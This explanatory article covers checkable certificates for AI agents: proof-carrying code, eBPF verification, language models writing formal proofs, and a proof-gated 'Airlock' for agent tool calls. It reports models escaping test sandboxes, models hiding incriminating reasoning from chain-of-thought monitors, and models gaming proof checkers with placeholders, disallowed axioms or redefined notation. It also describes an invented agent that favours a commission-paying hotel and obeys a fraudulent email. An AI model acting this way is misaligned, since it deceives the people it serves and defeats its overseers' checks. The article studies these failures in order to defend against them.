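# Checkable certificates between AI agents: proving that an action satisfies a policy without exposing the reasoning behind it

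## The problem: relying on an agent you can neither fully confine nor fully read

A checkable certificate is evidence that comes with a program, an action or an output, and that a small program can check against a precisely stated condition. In software the idea goes back at least to 1997, when George Necula described code that comes with a proof that it is safe, which the recipient can check before running it. Cryptographers separately developed very short proofs, and proofs that a reader can check without seeing the evidence behind them. The current interest comes from AI agents, mostly built around language models, that make purchases, send documents and write code on people's behalf, and that have begun to deal with agents belonging to others.

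*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that wants a three-night trip and a visa, and whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange both. Among the family's conditions are that the agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, fees included, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agency built this agent and runs it for its own business, so the family cannot look inside. The agent might make a mistake, favour a hotel that pays the agency a commission, or obey an email, supposedly from the visa office, that asks for the passport at a different address.

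Telling the agent about the conditions is not enough, because an agent can fail to follow instructions. Between people, a contract and the prospect of a lawsuit would provide much of the assurance. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an AI agent is not generally a legal person that must answer for a breach. The agency may still be liable, but compensation cannot recover a passport scan that has gone to a thief, so the family needs some assurance before the agent acts.

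### Confining the agent

One familiar answer is boundary enforcement, or confinement, which controls what the other agent can touch and ignores what it may be thinking. It usually combines limited permissions, such as a payment card with a spending cap, with a sandbox. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which limit the code a model can execute and the effects it can have outside. Confinement is attractive because a working boundary constrains a malicious agent as well as an honest one.

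But whoever guards the boundary sees only the request, not why it is safe. Suppose the agency's agent has committed 900 EUR and now asks to book a room for 1,050. The total would be 1,950, which looks within the limit. But if the hotel's terms allow a booking fee of up to 5 per cent on the new room, the total could reach 2,002.50, which is over it. To decide, the guard needs the running total, the fee terms and any charges that earlier bookings may still add, none of which appear in the request. The guard can fall back on a cruder rule that needs only the request, such as a ceiling of 500 EUR per payment. That rule would block the harmless 900 EUR booking but allow five payments of 500, which add up to 2,500.

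The passport condition is better suited to enforcement at a boundary. A rule that permits only one recipient is enough, provided it applies to every route by which the document could leave.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with a self-driving car. Anyone can recognise a crash as an unsafe state, but it is far harder to list all the situations in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to one. Whoever writes a permission rule has to list these situations in advance, without forbidding so much that the car can't drive.

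Attempts to confine an agent can also fail, as two developers found in 2026 when models under test reached the real systems of outside organisations. OpenAI reports that its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a misconfigured test environment left a route to those systems open, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in them. Both developers were measuring hacking ability, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary booking agent would break out, but better evidence that specialists with strong reasons to seal an environment can fail to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws roughly that lesson, advising against relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The family is in a weaker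 position than either developer because it does not own the machine that the agency's agent runs on.

### Reading the agent

The other familiar answer is to inspect the agent to find out why it does what it does. An inspector can read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, or examine the model's internals, the numerical activity inside the network. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can identify some aspect of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the intention out. In the travel case, inspection might reveal the commission behind the choice of hotel, which a spending cap would not reveal.

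The other side may have good reasons to refuse inspection. The agency will not want a customer to see its margins, and the developer of the underlying model may object too. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats the chain of thought as protected because it can contain information that the final answer omits, which makes it especially valuable for training a rival model. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. An agency that rents its model from such a developer may have no raw reasoning to share, even if it wants to.

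Access to an agent's reasoning is of little use unless the reasoning is legible, meaning that a reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning that the written reasons actually produced the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in reading chains of thought, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. That warning is supported by OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), which reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could better control its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there.

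That finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it does not show that Astra hides its reasons in everyday work. OpenAI also judged Astra the better aligned of the two models overall. These caveats only partly reassure the family, because it has to deal with an agent acting on somebody else's instructions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. It concluded, from what its researchers call imperfect proxies, that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

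### Asking for evidence

With a certificate, the family can let the agency's agent reason privately and in any way, but requires each proposed booking to come with evidence that the booking meets the conditions. The agency's agent has to find that evidence, so the family's side only has to check it.

This arrangement is useful because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A Sudoku with 30 printed digits has 51 blank cells, and there are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them, nearly all wrong, so the solver needs search or clever deduction. To check a completed grid, a reader only has to confirm that the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes each contain every digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed digits are unchanged. The reader doesn't need to trust the solver, because the check is equally reliable whether the grid came from an expert's deduction or a known liar's lucky guess.

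Computers solve newspaper Sudokus almost instantly, so for them the gap between solving and checking is small at that size. The gap widens for larger grids because checking remains quick, while nobody knows a method that is always fast for arbitrarily large puzzles. Ciliberto and colleagues connect their scheme to the same intuition, which lies behind the P versus NP question, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

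The literature has names for the parts of such an arrangement, though they vary from field to field.

The *prover* is the untrusted agent that produces the certificate, here the agency's agent. The *verifier* is the party or program that checks the certificate and accepts or rejects. That could be the family's own agent, or a checking program that both sides agreed on beforehand. The *policy* is the precise condition that the verifier requires an action or program to satisfy. For the trip it is short enough to write as a formula:

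spent ≤ 2,000 and recipients ⊆ {consulate}

The second half means that the set of parties who have received the passport contains nobody except the consulate.

The *witness* is the data that makes a claim true. For the Sudoku it is the filled-in grid. For the budget it might be the list of bookings so far, with the price and fee terms of each. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives the general form of a claim with a witness:

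there is some w for which R(pub, w) = 0

Here pub is the public information about the proposed action, w is the witness, and R is the policy translated into algebra, so that its value is zero exactly when the condition holds. The verifier needs evidence that a suitable w exists but doesn't need to see it. In the Sudoku example, the solver shows the completed grid, so the witness itself is the certificate. An agency that wants to keep its negotiated prices private would prefer a zero-knowledge certificate, which proves that a suitable w exists without revealing it.

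A checking procedure must also meet two standards that can conflict. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim, always or except with a small stated probability. The Sudoku check is sound without exception, because no wrong grid passes it. Cryptographic proofs usually have a soundness error, a tiny chance that a false claim is accepted, and many are secure only under assumptions about what an attacker can compute. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless, because it rejects true claims too. In the travel case, the family could lose money or a passport if the check is unsound, and miss out on a hotel it could have afforded if the check is incomplete.

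Even in a complete proof system, an honest prover may need a long search to find a proof that can be checked in an instant. In the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent whose proof fails may repair it or choose another action, but the system carries out no action without an accepted proof.

Finally, the *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee that the action satisfies the policy. Certificates shrink the trusted base but don't eliminate it. Ciliberto and colleagues' trusted base excludes the agent and consists of a small proof checker, the openly published software that runs the checker and carries out approved actions, and the descriptions of what each tool does. The tool descriptions deserve the most suspicion. If the description of the booking tool omits the 5 per cent fee, the agency's agent can supply a valid proof that the second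 room fits the budget, and the family can still owe 2,002.50. Gabbay's approach relies on other components, including the compiler that turns the policy into algebra and the parameters of the proof system.

### What a certificate can be about

Certificates differ in what they cover, and much confusion comes from reading one kind as though it were another.

A certificate can cover every run of a program. Suppose the agency sends the family a small booking program to run on its own computer, with a certificate establishing that no run, on any input, commits more than 2,000 EUR. The family checks the certificate once and can then run the program as often as it likes. Proving this much requires code that can be analyzed mathematically, which rules out most of what happens inside a large language model.

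A certificate may instead cover a single action, such as making a particular booking at a particular price and time. Gabbay takes this approach, as do Ciliberto and colleagues, because a proof about the action does not depend on how the agent arrived at it, so the agent can remain a black box. But each new action needs a new certificate, since proof that Monday's booking satisfies the policy is no evidence that Tuesday's does.

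A certificate can also establish that a particular computation took place, such as a given model producing an answer or a given safety filter running. The agency might promise to pass every outgoing message through an agreed filter for personal data. A certificate could then show that this filter, and not a weakened copy, processed the message and returned "clean". Gabbay points to a cryptographic method, zero-knowledge virtual machines, which issue receipts showing that a piece of code executed correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues use a hardware-based method, remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which program is running on it. Both parties use this to check the enforcement software before they commit to the contract.

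Evidence that the agreed filter ran doesn't show that the filter is any good. Similarly, a family could have evidence that the approved model chose their hotel and still not know whether it fits their budget. If they have proof that the booking fits, then for budget purposes they don't need to know which model picked it.

### Signatures and logs

Digital signatures and logs are older tools that resemble certificates, but neither can prove in advance that an action will comply with a policy. Gabbay's argument for certificates starts from this gap. A digital signature proves that the sender knew a certain secret key, so the agency's agent can put a valid signature on a booking for 2,400 EUR even if the policy forbids it. A good log can show the family that the passport went to the wrong address, at what time and at whose request, but only after it has gone.

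He proposes certificates as an addition to both, and the three fit together easily. Each of his certificates names the policy and the proposed action alongside the proof, so the agency's agent cannot attach a valid proof for a cheap room to a request for an expensive one. Ciliberto and colleagues keep an append-only log of accepted requests and their proofs, which both parties can read. If a dispute arises later, the family and the agency can look up what the agent did and the proof that the verifier accepted.

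## Proof-carrying code: a program that arrives with its own safety proof

Proof-carrying code is machine code that comes with a formal proof that running it cannot break the recipient's rules. George Necula and Peter Lee developed it at Carnegie Mellon University for operating-system kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has access to all of the computer's memory, so faulty code inside it can crash or compromise the whole machine. Some applications would run much faster if they could install a little of their own code in the kernel, but the kernel then has to determine whether that code is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the application, as the prover, should supply a proof, so that the kernel, as the verifier, only has to check it.

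### How the scheme works

The verifier first publishes a policy in three parts. A precondition describes what will be true when the program starts, such as which memory addresses it may read. A set of logical rules fixes what counts as a proof. A procedure called the verification-condition generator turns any program into a logical formula, the program's verification condition. If this formula follows from the precondition, no run of the program can break the policy.

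The prover applies the procedure to its program, looks for a proof of the resulting formula, and sends the program and the proof together. The verifier recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If the check succeeds, the code runs at full speed with no further checks. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) points out that it is acceptable for the proof search to be slow or need human help, because it happens only once and away from the verifier's machine.

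The procedure comes from an idealised model of the processor, which in Necula and Lee's case was the DEC Alpha. Before every memory access, the idealised machine tests whether the policy allows it, and halts if not. The real Alpha makes no such tests, but a valid proof shows that they would always succeed, so the Alpha can run the program safely.

### A worked example

Necula and Lee describe a kernel that keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag and a data word. A process may install code to work on its own entry, and that code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel starts the code with the address of the entry in register r0, and the data word sits 8 bytes further on. Writing mem(a) for the contents of address a, the precondition is:

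readable(r0) and readable(r0 + 8) and (if mem(r0) ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8))

A further clause states that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value, which matters because addition on the processor wraps round at 2⁶⁴.

Necula and Lee's own sample program adds one to the data word and takes seven instructions. A simpler program, which overwrites the data word with whatever is in register r1, needs only four:

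```
1  LDQ r2, 0(r0)    load the tag into r2
2  BEQ r2, 1        if r2 is zero, skip the next instruction
3  STQ r1, 8(r0)    store r1 in the data word
4  RET              return
```

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. For each instruction, it writes down what must be true just before that instruction for the rest of the program to be safe.

- Before instruction 4, nothing is required, because this policy makes no demands on how things stand when the program returns. The condition is simply "true".
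- Before instruction 3, the address it writes to must be writable: writable(r0 + 8).
- Before instruction 2, there are two cases. If r2 is zero, the program jumps to the return and needs nothing. Otherwise it goes on to the store. The condition is therefore: if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8).
- Before instruction 1, the address of the tag must be readable. The instruction also puts the tag into r2, so the generator replaces r2 in the later condition with mem(r0).

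The result is the verification condition for the whole program:

readable(r0) and (if mem(r0) ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8))

The prover has to show that this follows from the precondition for every possible value of the registers and memory. That is easy here because the precondition already contains both halves, and the proof only has to extract them. The seven-instruction program reaches the tag by adding 8 to the address and then subtracting 8, so its proof also needs an arithmetic step showing that the two cancel. Necula and Lee's system found that proof automatically, and their checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

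Now suppose that the prover deletes the branch, so that the program loads the tag and then writes to the data word regardless. The condition becomes:

readable(r0) and writable(r0 + 8)

The precondition guarantees a writable data word only when the tag is not zero. For an entry with a zero tag and a protected data word, the precondition is true and the new condition is false, so the new condition does not follow from the precondition. If the logical rules are sound, nobody can prove that it does, regardless of skill or computing time.

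A prover can also fail on a safe program, because no method can settle every formula of this kind. It can then add a run-time test to the program, similar to the branch in the example, which makes the proof easier but slows the program.

### Why tampering does no harm

An attacker might alter the file before it reaches the kernel. Changing the code usually changes the formula that the kernel computes, so the old proof no longer proves it. Changing the proof usually introduces an invalid step or makes it prove the wrong formula. The kernel accepts an altered file only if it contains a valid proof for its current code, which means that code also satisfies the policy. The kernel therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or who has handled it since.

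The proof guarantees only what the policy requires, however. A packet filter, for example, is a small program that picks out the packets an application wants from incoming network traffic. An attacker could replace it with a filter that rejects everything and attach a valid proof that the new filter uses memory safely. A user who also needs the program to do its job needs a stronger policy or some assurance about where the program came from.

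### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on four packet filters they wrote by hand in assembly language. Under their policy, a filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, could write only to the scratch area, and could not change certain registers. All jumps had to go forward, which rules out loops and guarantees that the filter finishes.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Total size with proof (bytes) | Time to check proof (ms) |
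|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and checking one took at most 25 kilobytes of working memory. Necula and Lee ran the filters on a 175 MHz machine, using 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network, and compared their speed with that of equivalent filters made safe in other ways.

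The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than the standard Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. They ran about 25% faster than filters protected by Software Fault Isolation, which inserts checking instructions into the machine code. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a programming language whose compiler adds safety checks where it cannot rule out a bad access.

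The comparison with Software Fault Isolation is the most informative, because Necula and Lee added the checks to the same hand-written code, so the difference in speed comes from the checks. If anything, they favored Software Fault Isolation by letting its filters read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory even when the packet was shorter. The Modula-3 comparison also reflects the advantage of careful hand-written assembly over a compiler's output.

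Checking the proof delays the start, so a proof-carrying filter must process enough packets to make up for that delay before it saves time overall. The TCP filter reached that point after 1,200 packets when compared with the Berkeley Packet Filter, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with Software Fault Isolation. The recorded network carried roughly 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets would take less than half a minute.

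None of the four filters contains a loop. Loops make the proofs much harder because the generator cannot work backwards through one unless somebody supplies an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution returns to the top. For a routine that adds up a list, Necula's invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The proof must show that the invariant is true on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies whatever must hold after the loop. Necula and Lee certified one routine with a loop, a 39-instruction network checksum, but had to write the invariants by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the C version in the kernel, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

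### Shrinking the trusted base

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C. But a verifier also has to trust the logical rules, the precondition and the verification-condition generator, and the generator can be large. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that one later system's generator was 23,000 lines of C. A bug in the generator leads the two sides to prove and check the wrong formula. For example, if the generator omitted the test on store instructions, the program without the branch would have the condition "readable(r0)", and the prover could supply a valid proof of it.

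To fix this, Appel removed the generator. He defined the processor directly in logic, as a relation between the state of the registers and memory before and after each instruction. An instruction that would break the policy has no next state. A program is safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, every state it can reach has a next state. The prover has to prove this from basic axioms of logic and arithmetic. It can still use shortcuts, such as rules for reasoning about types or working backwards through code, but it has to prove those too. This moves work and risk from the verifier to the prover.

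*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker of this kind built for the Sparc processor. Its trusted base was 2,668 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java and between 50,000 and 200,000 for various ordinary Java systems. The checking program was only 803 of those lines. The other 1,865 stated what had to be proved, and most of them described how Sparc instructions work. So even a nearly minimal checker depends on a long description of the processor, much as the family depends on an accurate description of the booking tool.

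### Checking kernel extensions today

Linux now has the packet-filter problem on a much larger scale. Users can load small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley Packet Filter. These programs arrive without proofs, so a component called the eBPF verifier has to work out whether each one is safe before it runs. This requires a complicated analysis, all of it inside the trusted base. Sun and Su report in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that the verifier's complexity and frequent updates continue to introduce bugs that let unsafe programs through.

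The analysis also rejects some safe programs because it is approximate. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) gives an example in which a program fills a 32-bit number with copies of its sign bit, producing 0 or −1. The program then takes the bitwise AND of that result and −134, which gives 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the value is −136, so it can never run. But the eBPF verifier tracks a range of values that includes −136, so it checks the branch anyway, finds a forbidden instruction there and rejects the program.

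Sun's system, BCF, lets the kernel request a proof at that point from an automatic solver running outside it, instead of rejecting the program. The solver returns a proof, and a checker inside the kernel verifies each step. In this example the proof had 715 steps and took 17 kilobytes. The solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, and the checker has about 5,000. With BCF the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The largest proofs, at up to 8.4 megabytes, took about three seconds or less to check.

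The figure of 403 may overstate how many different problems BCF solves. In his first response to the proposal, Starovoitov (2025), a kernel maintainer, said that many of the failures he had looked at were similar. He also asked how the 512 programs related to the roughly 1,500 in Sun's repository.

BCF also differs from the 1996 scheme in that the kernel still relies on its existing analysis and uses proofs only to make that analysis more precise. The trusted base therefore grows by the size of the checker, and bugs that already let unsafe programs through would remain.

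*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a preliminary prototype closer to Necula and Lee's design. A program outside the kernel finds the invariants and the proof, and a small checker inside the kernel validates them against a fixed set of rules, without searching for anything. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) divides the work in a similar way. Fink's prototype handles only some eBPF programs, and he treats the policy itself as a central difficulty, because it has to cover every kernel function that a program may call and change as the kernel does. The kernel may also translate eBPF into machine code after checking it, and that translation has to be correct as well. Necula and Lee's scheme avoided this problem because its proofs were about the machine code that would actually run.

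### Who writes the proofs?

Necula and Lee's theorem prover took five to ten seconds to produce a proof for a packet filter, and sometimes needed a programmer's help with the arithmetic. They considered the difficulty of automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. It remains a serious obstacle for large programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, by He, Li and colleagues, still calls the construction of large proofs "highly manual".

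Language models could remove much of this cost, because they can try again, with the checker's error message in hand, whenever a proof fails.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write both a program and a proof that it met a given formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The sets of tasks differed, so the percentages are only a rough guide to which language is easiest. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs a more detailed proof. However, a recipient who accepts the solver's result without a separate proof has to trust the solver.

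Results in Lean have improved a lot since then. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the nine models in the 2025 test together solved 25.4% of Verina, a set of 189 tasks. *P³* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% on its own and 74.6% when it planned the program and the proof together. Some of that improvement comes from the set-up, because the later model worked as an agent with Lean's tools, while the 2025 models had five attempts at each task.

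An agent that plans a program and its proof together can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. Proving something about existing code can be much harder. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) quotes results published with VeriContest, a May 2026 set of 946 programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of them, but when given finished code and a specification and allowed to change neither, it produced an acceptable Verus proof for only 13.95%.

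Scale makes real software harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the code and proofs for 43 multi-part projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, and counted a project as solved only if every specification had a proof. The strongest agent solved 27 projects, and ten remained unsolved by any agent. The agents tended to work on each specification separately when they needed intermediate results that several proofs could share, and changing code in one place could break proofs elsewhere. Agents have done better on other project-level tests. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Code with the model Opus 5 solved all 100 proof tasks at a high effort setting and 99 at a low one. These results suggest that proof-writing is no longer a general barrier, but that a prover still can't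 count on finding a proof for a large program.

Models also generate proofs that could pass a checker without establishing the claim. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and Verus lets a programmer assume a falsehood, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc and colleagues screened for such tricks, including some they discovered during their experiments. Ye and colleagues copied only the permitted parts of each submission into a fresh project, and rejected proofs that relied on unapproved axioms. On one benchmark, the FORALL agent with Opus 5 at low effort scored 100 under the benchmark's rules, but 89 when proofs that used disallowed axioms were excluded. *LARK* (2026), a paper on verifying code for graphics processors, cites cases where models asked to annotate a program for verification changed the program instead. In proof-carrying code, such a change cannot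 get an unsafe program accepted, because the verifier uses its own axioms and computes the condition to be proved from the code it is about to run. The change could still leave the user with a program that does the wrong thing.

As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger part of the difficulty. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still had a flaw that a formal specification could expose. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%, but asking it to write its own produced no improvement. Many of the specifications it wrote covered only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, but their breakdown implies that less than half did,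 since 51% failed even among the issues that the model resolved.

This problem is smaller for the kind of policy that Necula and Lee had in mind. The kernel's designers write one policy that every packet filter has to satisfy. A family's 2,000 EUR limit is similar, because one short condition applies to any booking program an agency might send. Somebody must write a new specification for each program only when the policy has to describe everything that program should do.

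### What the verifier gets to see

Proof-carrying code keeps the prover's reasoning private but exposes the program. The verifier needs the code to run it and to compute the verification condition, as well as the proof and any loop invariants. The prover can withhold the original source code, the failed attempts, and everything a model wrote while looking for the proof.

That may still reveal more than the travel agency wants. The family would learn nothing about the model that wrote the booking program, but an expert who took the machine code apart might find the rule that favours hotels paying a commission. The invariants could help the expert, because they describe what the program's data means at important points. Cryptographic methods can hide a proof, but the family needs the program itself to run it. To keep the rule secret, the agency would do better to leave the program on its own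 computers and prove to the family that each booking meets the conditions.

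## Requiring a proof with every action

Proof-carrying code certifies a program once, before it runs. Ciliberto and colleagues apply the idea to an AI agent's individual *tool calls*, which are requests for other software to do things like book a room or send an email. The agent attaches a proof to each call, and a program called the Airlock carries out the call only if the proof is valid.

### The travel contract

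The contract between the family and the travel agency has three clauses that must hold at every moment. Besides the limits on spending and on the passport, it requires every hotel that the agent books to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. As a formula:

spent ≤ 2,000 and recipients ⊆ {consulate} and rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

Before work starts, the Airlock takes custody of the passport and holds 300 EUR in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agent's goal is a confirmed booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. Once the agent proves that it has reached this goal, the Airlock pays the agency the 300 EUR without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the money. This prevents the family from withholding payment for finished work and the agency from collecting early.

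No formula defines a good hotel, so the two sides appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. Here the expert is a specific model with a specific prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews. Under the contract, its rating counts as true. The Airlock records the rating and returns the same one if an agent asks again about the same hotel with the same evidence. Otherwise, an agent could keep asking until the rating rose from, say, 5 to 7.

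A hotel could still write its description to get a high rating from the model. The parties can test an expert on borderline and adversarial examples before appointing it, but a proof shows only that the recorded rating is high enough.

### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock works out the statement to be proved from the contract, from descriptions of the tools, and from what the agent can see.

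The *state* describes everything relevant to the contract, such as the amount committed, the bookings, the ratings and who has received the passport. The *constraint* is the condition that the three clauses place on the state. The *view* is the part of the state that the agent may see, here all the task records and retrieved messages but not the contents of the passport. Each tool also has a *tool model*, which must cover every state that might arise while the tool runs, including those caused by failures and by outside events, such as an email arriving during the call. The tool model may also include things that never happen.

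Suppose the agent sees the view v and wants to call a tool with input i. Write C(s) if state s satisfies the constraint, and D(i, s, s′) if the tool model allows state s′ at some point during a call that starts in s. The agent's *obligation*, the statement it has to prove, is:

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):
(there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′)) and (for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′))

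A state is active when the contract is in force. The agent may not know the exact state, but it knows its observations and that the constraint has held so far. For every state that fits both facts, the tool model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must satisfy the constraint.

Suppose the agent has booked one night for 900 EUR and wants to book another, for 1,100 EUR, at a hotel rated 8. The amount in a booking request caps everything the hotel may charge, including fees. Under a simple model of the booking tool, either nothing changes and 900 EUR remains committed, or the booking is recorded and 2,000 EUR is committed. Both totals are within the limit, the rating is high enough, and nobody new has received the passport, so the agent can prove the obligation.

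With a cap of 1,101 EUR, the model allows a state with 2,001 EUR committed. The obligation is then false, so a sound checker will reject any supposed proof of it, even if the hotel would have charged only 1,000 EUR, because the model allows the full amount. The agent can try again with a lower cap. The earlier 1,050 EUR room with a fee of up to 5 per cent fails for the same reason, since it needs a cap of 1,102.50 EUR.

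The words "every state" matter most when the view hides something. If the family had hidden the running total and the bookings behind it, the agent could not have ruled out that the whole 2,000 EUR was already committed. It would then have been unable to prove that another paid booking was safe, however cheap, even if the remaining budget would have covered it.

The demand for at least one outcome is needed because a tool model can leave out situations in which nobody should use the tool. For example, the model of the settlement tool, which releases the escrow, covers only states in which the goal holds. If the agent calls this tool while the visa is still pending, the model allows no outcome. Every outcome then trivially satisfies the constraint, and without this demand the Airlock would pay for an unfinished job. Ciliberto and colleagues call the condition *enabledness*. It doesn't guarantee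 that the tool will finish, because the model also describes calls that never return.

The agent supplies only the proof, and the Airlock builds the statement to be proved from the agreed definitions. Lean, the proof language that Ciliberto and colleagues use, lets people define their own notation. If an agent could submit the statement as text, it might redefine a symbol so that the statement meant "true", and then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case from 2026 in which agents exploited changes of notation in a Lean submission system. The Airlock also accepts no unproved assumptions, so an agent cannot use Lean's "sorry" placeholder in place of a proof.

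### A partner hotel and a false email

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an invented session in which the agency's agent misbehaves. The Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it for 260 EUR before the expert has rated it. The tool model admits a state that contains this booking but no rating of at least 7, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times, so it books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 EUR instead.

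Later the agent reads the email that claims to come from the visa office and tries to send the passport to the address in it. The model of the sending tool allows a state in which that address has received the passport. That state breaks the constraint, so this call fails too. The agent can't paste the passport into another message because it never sees the contents, and every tool that can send the passport logs the recipient.

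The Airlock doesn't check for commissions or suspicious emails. Both requests fail as they would if an honest agent had made them by mistake. Not checking motives can also work against the family. If the expert had given the Belvedere a 7, the agent could have booked it purely for the commission, because no clause requires the agent to choose the hotel that suits the family best.

### Changes while the agent prepares a proof

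The situation can change while the agent writes a proof, which may take seconds or longer. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step*, in which it takes a fresh reading and then waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent chooses a number n and proves its obligation for every active state reachable within n control steps from any state that fits its view. The Airlock carries out the call only if at most n control steps and no other agent calls have occurred since that view. Each accepted proof authorises one call.

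This delay matters little for the travel budget, because only the agent's own bookings raise the total. It matters more when the agent claims its payment. If the goal requires a hotel to still be holding a room, the agent must prove that the reservation cannot lapse within the window. A larger n gives the agent more time but requires it to prove a stronger statement.

The control step needs its own justification, which the Airlock checks once, before the contract starts. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a company that lets an agent run cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is 1,000 EUR, the jobs cost up to 10 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. While the jobs run normally, the constraint must keep 50 EUR in reserve for a shutdown. If the control step waits one minute at a time, it may wait only while the bill is at most 940 EUR,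 because another minute and a shutdown could add 60 EUR. Above 940 EUR, it stops the jobs. The agent can't spend the reserve, because a call that might spend it would break the constraint.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues' central theorem is that the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. They prove it by induction. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraint. If a call begins in such a state, its accepted proof applies to that state, and the tool model includes everything the call can really do, so the constraint holds throughout the call and at its end, where the next operation begins. A similar argument covers the control steps.

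This theorem concerns the state as the tools describe it. A further theorem extends the guarantee to the world, for example from the recorded total to what hotels actually charge. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that a contract like the family's ends in at most one way. It may never start, because the initial conditions are not met. It may end in settlement, which can begin only if the goal holds, or termination, which requires an agreed reason such as a refused visa. If a contract with a deadline starts, settlement or termination begins by that deadline.

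Together, the theorems rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be true | Example from the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements | No bug in Lean's checker lets a false budget proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool model includes every state that the real tool can produce | A booking never adds more than the requested amount to the total |
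| Initialisation and control | The Airlock starts in a compliant state and stays compliant between calls | The escrow is in place at the start, and termination begins in time |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock carries out exactly the call whose proof it checked | An approved 1,100 EUR booking cannot turn into one for 1,500 EUR |
| Fidelity | The state remains a true description of the world | Every charge falls under an amount already on record |
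| Adequacy | A compliant state implies the protection that the parties specified | If recorded commitments stay within 2,000 EUR, so do actual charges |
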